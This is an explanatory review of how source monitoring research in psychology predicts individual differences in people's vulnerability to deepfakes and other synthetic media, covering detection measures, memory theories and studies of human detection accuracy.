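# Individual differences in vulnerability to synthetic media: what source monitoring research predicts

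## What are synthetic media, and what is source monitoring?

Synthetic media are images, audio and video that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or altered. Source monitoring is the set of processes people use to decide where a memory or belief came from, including whether they saw something happen, heard about it, read it or only imagined it. Psychologists have studied these processes since the early 1980s and have found that some groups, such as young children and older adults, make more errors than others. A fabricated recording can make an event that never happened look and sound real. People who encounter one have to judge where it came from, and may need to remember that judgement weeks later. Research on source monitoring might therefore help predict who is most vulnerable to fabricated recordings.

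### Forms of synthetic media

The US standards agency supplies a broad definition. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) applies the term "synthetic content" to information that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, and includes text, which the term "synthetic media" leaves out. In guidelines on the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) separates generation, in which a system produces new material (from a written prompt, for instance), from manipulation, in which it alters material that already exists. Five forms are common:

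- A generated face is a realistic portrait of a person who does not exist. A fraudster on a dating site may use one as a profile picture.
- A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body. Phone apps do this when they place the user in a scene from a film.
- A cloned voice imitates the speech of a particular person. One of the Commission's examples is a podcast in which copies of the regular presenters' voices discuss the news.
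- An edited photo starts from a real picture, as when a landlord uses AI to remove a damp patch from a photograph of a flat.
- A generated video shows a scene that no camera recorded, such as a politician giving a speech to a crowd.

In ordinary usage, a deepfake shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The AI Act defines the term more broadly, as AI content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a portrait of a person who does not exist can be a deepfake in EU law, though in ordinary usage it is only a synthetic image. The legal definition excludes trivial edits. The Commission mentions colour correction, noise reduction and the removal of a passer-by from the background as changes that may have little effect on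 whether a viewer judges the content authentic.

### Source monitoring and its three kinds

Suppose someone remembers hearing about a safety recall for a brand of baby food, but cannot remember whether the source was the news or a friend. If they wrongly decide it was the news, they give a friend's rumour the authority of a news report.

*Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry by Johnson and Mitchell, gives other everyday examples, such as deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it, and whether a story about a space alien invasion came from a tabloid or a news magazine. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues developed the main theory of source monitoring, which says that a memory usually carries no label naming its source, so people infer the source from whatever else they remember.

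Psychologists divide source monitoring according to the sources that a person has to tell apart:

- Reality monitoring separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. Wang (2018), in *Differential effects of emotion induced after encoding on item memory and reality-monitoring*, gives the example of having locked a door and having merely imagined locking it.
- External source monitoring separates two outside sources, such as two speakers, or a news report and a fabricated clip. A person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may attribute it to radio rather than television, to take an example from Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*.
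- Internal source monitoring separates two of a person's own thoughts or acts. Did I make that sarcastic remark in the meeting, or only think it?

Confusions about synthetic media are mostly of the external kind. Someone who watched a fabricated video did see it, but mistakes it for footage of a real event. Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* gives the example of videos that have circulated of Donald Trump and Elon Musk re-enacting scenes from the television series *Breaking Bad* and dancing to "YMCA" at a New Year's Eve party. Only the party footage was real. A person who saw both on the same phone, perhaps in the same week, may remember both well and still confuse which was real. Reality monitoring becomes relevant if the viewer then pictures the event and later mistakes that mental image for something they saw.

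The distinction limits what older research can show about deepfakes. Many laboratory studies, including much of the work on hallucinations, tested whether people could tell words they had heard from words they had imagined. A person who is poor at that task could still be quite good at telling a real news clip from a fake one.

### Item memory and source memory

Item memory is remembering that one encountered something, while source memory is remembering where, when or how one encountered it. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (2021) illustrates the difference with the example of a person who remembers enjoying a dish and needs to remember which restaurant served it.

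Recognising an item requires less complete information than naming its source. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) reviews experiments that controlled how long participants had to answer. Information about the item became available before information about the source. Later analysts doubted whether the original data could support that conclusion, but a stricter experiment found the same order. Source retrieval may still begin before item retrieval has finished.

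A synthetic clip can feel very familiar to someone who doesn't remember the warning that came with it.

### Three failures that "vulnerability" can mean

The European Commission tells publishers of AI content to consider whether children, the elderly or people with low digital literacy will see it, because such people "may be more easily deceived". Whether they are depends a good deal on what counts as being deceived. Take a fabricated video in which a mayor admits to accepting a bribe. A viewer can go wrong in three ways:

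- Misjudgement at viewing: the viewer takes the video for a genuine recording.
- Loss or confusion of the source: the viewer knew at the time that the video was fake, but a month later remembers the confession and believes it was on the evening news.
- Harmful belief or action: the viewer thinks worse of the mayor, forwards the video or changes their vote because of it.

In its account of how audiences consume synthetic content, NIST similarly distinguishes interpreting the content from reacting to it or acting on it. It also warns that cloned voices may mislead people into facilitating fraudulent transactions, in which case the harm comes from the action.

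A person can fail in one of these ways but not the others, because the failures happen at different times and depend on different things. Judgement at viewing depends on visible or audible flaws, what the viewer knows about the mayor, and how ready they are to doubt. Later memory depends on whether the viewer connected the warning with the video and can still retrieve that connection. Action also depends on motives, money and circumstances. An accountant may mistake a cloned voice for her director's but lose nothing, because her firm makes staff ring back on a known number before they pay. A student may spot every fake in a laboratory test but misremember one of them as news the following month. Many people could know and remember that a clip is fake, but share it anyway because it embarrasses a politician they dislike.

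The failures affect one another. A viewer who never realised that the mayor's video was fake cannot forget that it was. If that viewer later reports that the mayor confessed, the original misjudgement has persisted, and the viewer's memory may have worked well. Researchers who want to study source memory on its own must therefore tell participants which clips are fake, or count only the clips that each participant identified correctly.

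### Measuring detection

Detection is judging, while viewing or listening to a recording, whether it is real or synthetic. Researchers usually test it with a classification task, in which participants label each item in a mixed set as real or synthetic. The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers, but this reflects both sensitivity (how well a person distinguishes real from synthetic items) and response bias (a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item).

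Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates them. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, it applies to any area of psychology in which people must discriminate between two types of stimuli. The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that the person calls synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that the person calls synthetic. Then

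d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is d′, and a person who cannot tell real from synthetic at all has a d′ of 0. Bias is c: a positive value means a leaning towards "real", a negative value a leaning towards "synthetic". (At exactly 0% or 100% z is infinite, so researchers adjust such scores slightly.)

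Four invented viewers, each with equal numbers of real and synthetic items, show why the separation matters.

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Trusting | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Guessing | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |

The suspicious viewer catches more than twice as many fakes as the trusting viewer, though both are equally able to tell fakes from real recordings. Even the guesser catches more fakes than the trusting viewer. If a study reports only the share of fakes that people caught, readers can therefore mistake general distrust for skill. Distrust also leads people to reject genuine clips, which is a bigger problem where fakes are rare. If one clip in a hundred were synthetic, the suspicious viewer would have a 90% chance of catching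 it but would also reject about 59 genuine clips in every hundred.

### Measuring memory

A source memory test has a study phase and a test phase. In *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex in source monitoring*, Moseley, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018) showed participants 100 words on a screen. Participants heard a recorded male voice speak half of the words and imagined the same voice speaking the other half. After a break of 5 or 15 minutes, they saw the 100 words again, mixed with 50 new ones, and labelled each "heard", "imagined" or "new". In another common format, which Tanyas and colleagues describe as the standard one, participants first decide whether an item is old or new, and name its source only if they call it old. The same design suits synthetic media. Participants can watch real clips and clips labelled as fabricated, and later say which clips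 they have seen before and which of those were fabricated.

The test yields two scores. Wang calculated item memory as the proportion of old items a participant recognised minus the proportion of new items the participant wrongly called old. Source memory was the proportion of recognised old items that the participant attributed to the correct source. For example, a viewer who recognises 36 of 40 old clips and wrongly claims to have seen 4 of 40 new ones has an item memory score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If the viewer then names the right source for 27 of the 36, their source memory score is 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

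Guessing can distort the source score much as bias distorts detection. A viewer who has forgotten every source and always answers "real" will be right about all the real clips and wrong about all the fabricated ones. The wording of the question also matters. *Adaptive memory* (2025), a study of word memory, notes that a person who answers "no" to a single question about an item's source may not have recognised the item, may not have remembered its source, or may have guessed. The researchers asked about the item and the source separately, and used a statistical model to estimate recognition, source memory and guessing from the pattern of answers. An overall accuracy score can also hide the direction of errors. Garrison and colleagues found that healthy adults more often took imagined words for perceived ones than the reverse.

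False memory tests measure whether people remember events or details they did not experience. In the classic design, participants witness an event, and some then receive misleading information about it before everyone takes a memory test. The resulting change in memory is called the misinformation effect. A doctored photograph or a deepfake can serve as the misleading information. Other experiments present an event that never happened, with or without a fabricated recording, and ask participants whether they remember it. These experiments need a comparison group that does not see the recording, because some people will claim to remember an invented event without one. "I believe this happened" is also a weaker claim than "I remember seeing it on the news". A person who remembers watching a fake video has an accurate memory of the video, and the memory is false only if they recall the event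 itself or genuine coverage of it.

Harmful belief and action are harder to measure. Experimenters can ask participants what they now think of the mayor, or whether they would share the clip, but questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how people act. Fraud reports record real losses, though only those of victims who come forward.

### Comparing groups

Studies of age, mood or illness often report the difference between two groups as Hedges' g, which is the gap between the group averages measured in standard deviations. Hedges' g corrects a similar measure, Cohen's d, which is up to about 4% too high in samples of fewer than 50 people, according to *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), a paper on statistical software.

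## What does source monitoring theory predict about fabricated recordings?

In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed an account of how people tell memories of real events from memories of their own thoughts. In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended it to sources of every kind and called the result the source monitoring framework. Both papers appeared long before deepfakes, so the framework's predictions about deepfakes have to be inferred. It implies more about what viewers will remember later than about what they will believe at first sight.

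### How people infer a source

Since a memory carries no source tag, a person has to judge its origin from what it contains. The framework distinguishes five kinds of evidence:

- perceptual detail, such as colours or the pitch of a voice
- context, meaning where and when something happened
- meaning, or what the event was about
- emotion
- traces of the person's own thinking, such as the effort of building up a mental image or reasoning something through.

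Memories of perceived events usually contain more perceptual and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events usually contain more traces of thinking. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as *Source Monitoring* points out, so a person can only judge which source is more likely. Similar sources are harder to tell apart. Garrison and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to later claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

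Most source judgements are heuristic, meaning that they are quick and involve little deliberation. A viewer who can picture the mayor at his desk and hear him confess concludes that the confession must have been on the news. Systematic judgement is slower and brings in other knowledge. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, which becomes doubtful once the person recalls that Frank was out of town that day. The viewer might likewise doubt the confession after recalling that the mayor is still in office and nobody has charged him. People tend to make this effort when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when they are short of time, are distracted, or accept weak evidence.

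For public events, viewers usually depend on other people for the systematic check, because few of them were present (in the mayor's office, for example). In *Reality Monitoring*, a column for psychologists, Johnson called institutions such as the media, courts and universities "our cultural frontal lobes". Individuals check their memories against what these institutions report, so the check becomes unreliable when the institutions fail.

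Her comparison is to confabulation, which damage to the frontal lobes can cause. People who confabulate produce false memories, sometimes bizarre ones, without intending to deceive. The hippocampus acts earlier, binding the features of an event so that a face, a voice and a warning can later be recalled as one memory.

Brain scans of healthy people give a less definite picture of the frontal contribution. Turner, Simons and colleagues (2008), in *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, compared two tasks: recalling whether one had perceived or imagined something (reality monitoring), and recalling which of two lists it had appeared in. At the front of the prefrontal cortex, areas towards the side were active in both tasks, but areas near the midline responded differently in the two, which suggests that the tasks overlap only in part. Lavallé,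 Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, pooled nine scanning studies with 172 healthy participants. They found the expected activity near the midline, on the right, but only at a lenient statistical threshold. Moseley and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the midline and temporal areas in two experiments with 36 people each, and reality monitoring did not change.

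### Why a fabricated video passes as a perceived event

Johnson and Raye suggested that people may judge whether a memory came from outside by combining its features, with some counting for more than others. Simple arithmetic can illustrate this. Suppose a person rates each feature of a memory from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = 1.0 × perceptual detail + 0.8 × context − 1.2 × traces of thinking

and calls the memory "perceived" if the score is above 0.6. The weights, the threshold and the ratings below are all invented, and the formula leaves out meaning and emotion.

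| Memory | Perceptual detail | Context | Traces of thinking | Score | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event witnessed in person | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.12 | Perceived |
| Event only imagined | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.50 | Imagined |
| Fabricated video | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.04 | Perceived |
| Genuine news video | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.04 | Perceived |

All four judgements are correct, because the viewer did perceive the fabricated video on a screen at a particular time and place. A viewer can therefore be deceived even when reality monitoring works perfectly.

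A stricter threshold would not help. If the viewer raised it to 1.05, both the fabricated video and the genuine one would fail. A real event that the viewer had witnessed slightly less clearly, with perceptual detail of 0.7 instead of 0.8, would also fail because its score would drop to 1.02. To separate the two videos, the viewer needs information that is not in the formula, such as a remembered label, the name of the account that posted the clip, or the knowledge that the mayor was abroad that week. Telling the videos apart this way is external source monitoring, which is often the harder task.

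An early experiment supports that ranking. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had pairs of students take turns saying single words while other students listened. Later, the speakers were better than the listeners at identifying who had said each word. Speakers had to separate their own words from a partner's, while listeners had to separate the words of two other people. The speakers kept their advantage in a second experiment, in which cues restricted what they could say. Producing words may also make them easier to remember, so the type of source was perhaps not the only cause. But the result fits the framework, in which two outside sources leave similar kinds of evidence in memory. A real news clip and a good deepfake are more alike than two students' voices, so they should be even harder to tell apart in memory.

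### What research on seeing and imagining adds

The framework mainly concerns memory. Researchers also study how people distinguish seeing from imagining in the moment. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* notes that some psychologists call this reality testing. Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and their colleagues at University College London call it perceptual reality monitoring.

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) starts from the premise that imagination uses the same mental system as perception. Its example is imagining whether a couch will fit through a door, which is useful only if it draws on what the person has learned from watching real objects turn and tilt. Keeping a separate copy of that knowledge for imagination would be wasteful, but sharing one system creates a risk that people who imagine the couch indoors will come to believe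 they have already carried it in.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested how people avoid confusing what they imagine with what they see. Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a pattern of slanted stripes. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, the researchers faded in a real but faint pattern, slanted either the same way as the imagined stripes or at right angles to them. Participants then said whether a real pattern had appeared. The researchers asked each person only once, because anyone who knew that real patterns might appear would have started looking for them.

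Among the 272 participants in the analysis, 41% judged the pattern real when it matched what they were imagining, compared with 25% when it did not. In the matching group, those who judged it real rated the vividness of their mental image at 3.12 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had only imagined it. In a second experiment, the researchers showed no pattern, and the participants who wrongly reported one again had more vivid images.

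The results fit a simple model in which imagined and perceived signals add together, and a person calls the total real if it exceeds a threshold. Two other models fit less well. If people kept the signals separate, whether the patterns matched should not have mattered. If people discounted what they were deliberately imagining, a match should have made them less likely to call the pattern real. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, a brain-scanning study that Dijkstra also led, links the combined signal to the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples. Activity there predicted from trial to trial when people would confuse imagery with perception.

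Strength is probably not the only cue. *Imagery*, a paper on how mental images interact with perception, points out that people can form vivid images of impossible objects. People can also move many images at will, which they cannot do with real objects. But control is an imperfect cue too, because some images are involuntary. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that people must weigh several cues flexibly, which makes their account similar to Johnson's.

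Confidence gives little protection against mistaking imagination for perception. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports two experiments, with 102 and 111 participants, in which people tried to detect faint patterns while imagining the same pattern, a different one or nothing. Imagining the same pattern made people more likely to say it was there, but no better at telling whether it was. Their confidence shifted along with their answers, so they felt no less sure when imagination had misled them. When asked at the end, participants showed some awareness that imagining had influenced them, but this awareness was unrelated to whether their confidence reflected the influence on individual trials.

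These findings don't apply directly to deepfakes, although Dijkstra and Fleming warn that virtual signals, if strong enough, would become indistinguishable from reality, and mention virtual reality and brain stimulation. Participants in these experiments decide only whether there was any external input, as *Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* makes clear, and for a deepfake there always is. A fabricated video and a genuine one can be equally bright, sharp and loud, so a viewer with an ideal reality threshold would judge both to be external.

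"Real" has a different meaning when people judge whether a camera recorded an actual person, because they can doubt this without doubting that there is a face on the screen. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, asked adults to rate faces from certainly fake to certainly real. On average, participants rated generated faces as more real than photographs. Activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to untrustworthy faces, was lower for the generated ones. The researchers had discarded generated faces with obvious flaws, so the result applies to good fakes.

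Two ideas may carry over by analogy. First, thresholds depend on circumstances. In a 1910 experiment, Mary Cheves West Perky secretly projected faint pictures onto a wall while people imagined the same objects, and all of them mistook the pictures for their own imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that people then had little reason to suspect a projector, and that thresholds may have fallen as screens became common. Experience with synthetic media could similarly change how readily people call a recording genuine, but that would be a shift in response bias and might not improve sensitivity. Second, people can know that a kind of error occurs without recognizing it in a particular case. A viewer may know that convincing deepfakes exist and still feel certain that the mayor's confession is genuine. Experiments with striped patterns cannot establish either point for video.

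### Five predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the framework about how people differ. We specify which of the three failures each one covers: misjudging a recording, forgetting where it came from, or acting on it.

1. **Weak source memory should matter little at viewing.** While a new clip is playing, the viewer judges what is on the screen and has no earlier source to recall. A person who constantly forgets who told them what can still notice that the mayor's lips are out of step with his words. Scores on source memory tests should therefore have only a weak relationship with sensitivity (d′) in detection tasks, once researchers allow for general mental ability. There is an exception for clips that the viewer has met before. Someone who remembers yesterday's fact-check has an advantage over someone who has forgotten it.

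2. **Source errors should grow with delay, because the source fades before the content.** This follows even if every part of a memory fades at the same rate. Suppose a viewer stores five features of the mayor's video, one of which is the label "AI-generated", and each has an independent 50% chance of lasting a month. If any one feature is enough for recognition, the viewer has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, chance of recognising the video, but only a 50% chance of remembering the label. Real features do not fade so independently. The imbalance should remain, however, wherever recognition can draw on many features and the source depends on one or two. The prediction covers only viewers who knew that the video was fake.

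3. **People who bind content to source poorly should lose labels and warnings first.** Such a person might remember the confession as well as anyone else, and might also remember that one of the week's videos carried a warning, but not which one. Older adults are obvious candidates, because ageing impairs source memory more than item memory, according to *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*. A fair test would compare groups who remember the clips equally well, since otherwise general forgetting could explain the result. It would also have to check that everyone noticed the warning in the first place.

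4. **Mental load should harm source memory more than item memory.** Binding takes attention, and poor attention during learning does more damage to source memory than to recognition, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* reports. A person who watches the video while answering messages should recognise it later but often be wrong about where it came from. Load at the time of remembering should also cause errors, because it leaves less capacity for systematic judgement. Whether load makes a fake harder to spot in the first place is a separate matter, on which source memory has little bearing.

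5. **Reality monitoring deficits should predict confusion between imagined and watched events, and only indirectly predict acceptance of deepfakes.** Suppose a viewer watches the confession and then pictures the mayor pocketing an envelope of cash, which the video never showed. If the image is vivid and comes easily (say 0.7 for perceptual detail, 0.5 for context and 0.3 for traces of thinking), the invented formula gives 0.74, and the viewer "remembers" seeing the envelope. People with a reality monitoring deficit, including some patients with psychosis, should make this mistake more often. Believing the confession itself is a different mistake, because the viewer did not imagine it. There could still be an indirect link if the same people also check evidence less carefully, or if the imagined envelope makes a doubtful video seem better supported.

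None of the five predicts harmful action directly, since that also depends on motives and circumstances.

The prediction about delay is the least distinctive, because almost any theory of memory predicts that people forget more as time passes. Finding that memory for source and content faded together would be more informative, because it would count against applying the framework here. The predictions about viewing and reality monitoring could more easily turn out to be wrong. The distinction between judging a recording and remembering its source would be less useful than it looks if source memory scores strongly predicted detection, or if people with poor reality monitoring were much worse at spotting deepfakes and no worse at anything else.

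### Rival accounts of false memory

Two other theories explain many of the same errors. Researchers often test both with lists of related words. In a typical example, people who have heard "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" later remember hearing "needle", which was not on the list.

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, holds that people store two kinds of memory trace at the same time. A verbatim trace preserves the surface of an experience, such as the exact words, the mayor's tie or a label in the corner of the screen. A gist trace preserves its meaning, such as that the mayor admitted taking a bribe. Verbatim traces usually become inaccessible sooner. False memories arise when people rely on gist after losing access to the surface details that could have corrected it. For example, a listener wrongly accepts "needle" as part of a list about sewing because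 it fits the gist and they have no clear memory of the actual words.

On this account, too, errors about a labelled deepfake should grow with delay. The theories differ on what would prevent those errors. If the label is just another surface detail, fuzzy-trace theory predicts that it will fade quickly, however clearly the viewer saw it. A warning that changes the clip's meaning, such as "Someone forged this video to smear the mayor", should last longer because it is itself a gist, and it competes with the gist of the confession. Source monitoring theorists could also accept that such a warning works better, because meaning is one of the features people use to judge a source. But they would stress whether the viewer had linked the warning to that particular clip and looked for it when remembering.

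The theories also differ on whether video creates more false memories than text. People can take the same gist from watching the confession as from reading about it, so the gist account suggests that the two might produce similar numbers of false memories after a delay. The source monitoring framework suggests that video might produce more. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, explain that a doctored video may make an event feel more familiar and easier to picture, and people can mistake both for signs that it happened. Yet in their experiment on invented film remakes, deepfake clips produced no more false memories than short written descriptions. That result fits the gist account better, but the experiment was not a strong test because the researchers counted participants as having a false memory even if they said only that they had heard of the remake, which requires no visual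 detail.

Fuzzy-trace theory and source monitoring theory differ more clearly in their predictions about age. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that some false memories become more common between early childhood and adulthood, because young children are less likely to connect separate items through their meaning. After watching several clips that each hint at corruption, adults might be more likely than five-year-olds to remember an accusation that none of the clips contained. If poor source monitoring alone explained such errors, the children should make more of them.

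Activation-monitoring theory, associated with Henry Roediger, Kathleen McDermott and their colleagues, divides the error into two steps. Hearing "thread" and "haystack" activates the related word "needle" in the listener's memory. Later, the listener fails to recognize that the word came to mind without anyone saying it. This second step is source monitoring, taken largely unchanged from source monitoring theory. The first step adds an explanation of where the false material comes from.

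Activation-monitoring theory is most useful for details that viewers supply themselves. Johnson found that people who had heard a story about a spy throwing a secret document into the fireplace often falsely recognised a statement that the spy had burned it. Similarly, a fabricated clip of the mayor meeting a builder in a car park might bring "bribe" to mind even if nobody in it mentions money. The theory predicts more of these errors when a viewer has seen many related stories, and fewer when the viewer has the time and motive to check. Fuzzy-trace theorists would also expect related stories to strengthen the gist, but would expect surviving verbatim detail to protect against these errors.

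Activation explains much less about a fabricated confession, because the viewer watched it, whereas "needle" was missing from the list in the word-list experiments. To distinguish between the theories, researchers could vary the wording of the warning and the number of related stories, then test viewers after both a short and a long delay. They would need to ask separately about the clip, its label and any details that viewers had added.

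## How well do people spot synthetic media, and why are some better than others?

When the fakes are good, most people are barely better than chance at telling them from genuine recordings. In one of the broadest tests, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Di Cooke and three colleagues (2024) showed 1,276 people images, audio clips, silent videos and videos with sound in an online survey that imitated a news feed, and asked which were synthetic. Participants were right 51.2% of the time. They did best on videos with sound (54.5%) and worst on still images (49.4%). The fakes came from tools available by March 2024, when the paper was first posted.

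They also leaned towards answering "real". They correctly classified 64.6% of the authentic items, but only 38.8% of the items with synthetic content. The hit rate is therefore 38.8% and the false alarm rate is 100 − 64.6 = 35.4%, which gives

d′ = z(0.388) − z(0.354) ≈ 0.09

c = −½[z(0.388) + z(0.354)] ≈ 0.33

Both values are approximate because they come from percentages pooled across all participants. When some people are trusting and others suspicious, pooling usually makes d′ look a little smaller than it is. Still, a d′ this close to zero means that participants could barely tell the two kinds of item apart. Among synthetic videos with sound, they did slightly worse when the sound was genuine (43.4% correct) than when it was also synthetic (49%).

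Reviews that pool many studies put the average slightly higher. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants and several types of fakes. Average accuracy was 56.1%, which is above chance, and participants did better on real faces than on fake ones. An older review, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), covered 56 papers on images, audio, video and text. The abstract of its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average of 55.5%, but the uncertainty range (48.9% to 62.1%) includes chance. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), an earlier survey, tested more than 3,000 people, who scored below 50% on images and no higher than 60% on anything else.

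### Why some studies find much higher accuracy

Results vary far more between individual studies than these averages suggest. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and decided that their methods differed too much to pool the results.

One reason accuracy varies is the generator used to make the fakes. In *Conspiracy thinking and social media use are associated with ability to detect deepfakes*, Nas and de Kleijn (2024) showed 130 people 174 silent clips of celebrities. Two-thirds were face swaps from Celeb-DF, a collection published in 2020. Participants were right 80% of the time. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) made portraits with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, then adjusted their colour and sharpness to match real photographs.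 Participants scored 52% on celebrities. They scored 43% on people who do not exist, which means they called those generated faces real more often than the photographs. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes another study in which people detected far fewer images from more advanced generators.

But newer fakes are not always harder to spot. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) reports 60% accuracy on a set of videos, half of them genuine and half from three recent systems, including Google's Veo 3. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports 65% accuracy on faces from Adobe Firefly. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) also reports 65%, using faces from the website Generated Photos.

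| Study | What people judged | Generator | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nas and de Kleijn | Silent celebrity clips | Celeb-DF face swaps (2020) | 80% | 1.72 | 0.05 |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | Images, audio and video | Public tools up to March 2024 | 51% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Kramer and colleagues | Faces of invented people | ChatGPT with DALL·E | 43% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| Kramer and colleagues | Celebrity faces | ChatGPT with DALL·E | 52% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
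| Sulimani and colleagues | Cropped grey faces | Generated Photos | 65% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | Adobe Firefly | 65% | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voices | ElevenLabs voice clones | 54% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

(A positive c is a leaning towards "real". Ivory and colleagues define c the other way round, so their signs are reversed in the table. The d′ values for the first two studies and for Sulimani and colleagues come from pooled percentages, as does c for the first two.)

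How well people spot synthetic media also depends on the genuine items they see alongside it. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) mixed polished ChatGPT-4o faces with poor webcam photographs of real people, and most participants mistook the generated faces for the real ones.

Some samples are unusual. The Leiden participants were mostly students, with an average age of 20, and the best scorer won €10. Anyone can take the online quiz in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), but those who do may be more interested in fakes than most people, and more practised at spotting them.

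Forewarning probably also makes people more suspicious of what they watch. Appel and Prietzel (2022), in *The detection of political deepfakes*, showed Germans a 2019 deepfake in which Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, endorsed his opponent Jeremy Corbyn. When the researchers asked viewers what had gone through their minds, without mentioning fakery, 41% said or suspected that the video was fake. In a second study, they told a new group that computers can now manipulate videos, and this group gave the same clip an average of 5.3 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated). The two studies used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

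People can also be suspicious of genuine media. Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025), in *Too beautiful to be fake*, showed 145 people 109 photographs of real faces and told them that about half were AI-generated. Most participants judged a large share of the photographs fake, often with high confidence. When researchers tell participants to expect fakes, the results may therefore overstate both how many fakes people would catch in daily life and how many genuine recordings they would reject.

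Viewing time is a less convincing explanation for the differences between studies. Cooke and colleagues suspect that people did worse in their survey than in many others because it resembled ordinary browsing, whereas other researchers had allowed unlimited time, given instant feedback or told participants what share of the items would be fake. But Ivory and colleagues found 65% accuracy when they showed each face for under three seconds, while Kramer and colleagues set no time limit and found accuracy at or below chance. Ivory's participants had first seen labelled examples and practised with feedback, which may have helped more than extra time would have.

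### Object recognition and face recognition

The trait with the largest measured effect is a general ability to recognise objects. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2026) gave people several matching and memory tests with pictures of objects, and estimated this ability from what the scores had in common. They compared it with the same people's ability to tell real faces from faces made by StyleGAN, an older type of generator. Each of their two studies had 250 participants.

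According to the paper's supplement, people whose object recognition was one standard deviation better scored about 0.49 standard deviations higher at spotting AI faces in the first study and 0.40 higher in the second. After the researchers controlled for object recognition, performance was essentially unrelated to face recognition in the first study (−0.01) and to general intelligence in the second (−0.01). Their models explained 23% and 16% of the differences between people, so most of the variation has other causes.

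The first estimate depends heavily on which participants are included. The main analysis excluded everyone who failed an attention check. When the researchers instead analysed the first 250 participants, including those who had failed, the effect of object recognition fell from 0.49 to 0.17 and the effect of face recognition rose to 0.16, although only 32 people differed between the samples. The two abilities were also so closely correlated (0.81) that it is hard to separate their effects. The second study's estimate is more stable, falling only from 0.40 to 0.36 after the same change.

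In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images*, the researchers suggest that people with this ability have an advantage because their visual processing is robust under difficult conditions. They doubt that these people notice more flaws. Scores stayed stable when people retook the test, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*.

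In Gauthier's later experiments with ChatGPT-4o faces, on 68 and 101 people, most participants could tell the generated faces and the webcam photographs apart. Many labelled them the wrong way round, presumably because the generated faces were smoother and looked more like proper photographs. People with better object recognition were more likely to label them correctly, even after Gauthier controlled for age, gender and intelligence. Seeing a difference and knowing which pictures are generated may therefore be separate skills, and a low score on a detection test could reflect a lack of either.

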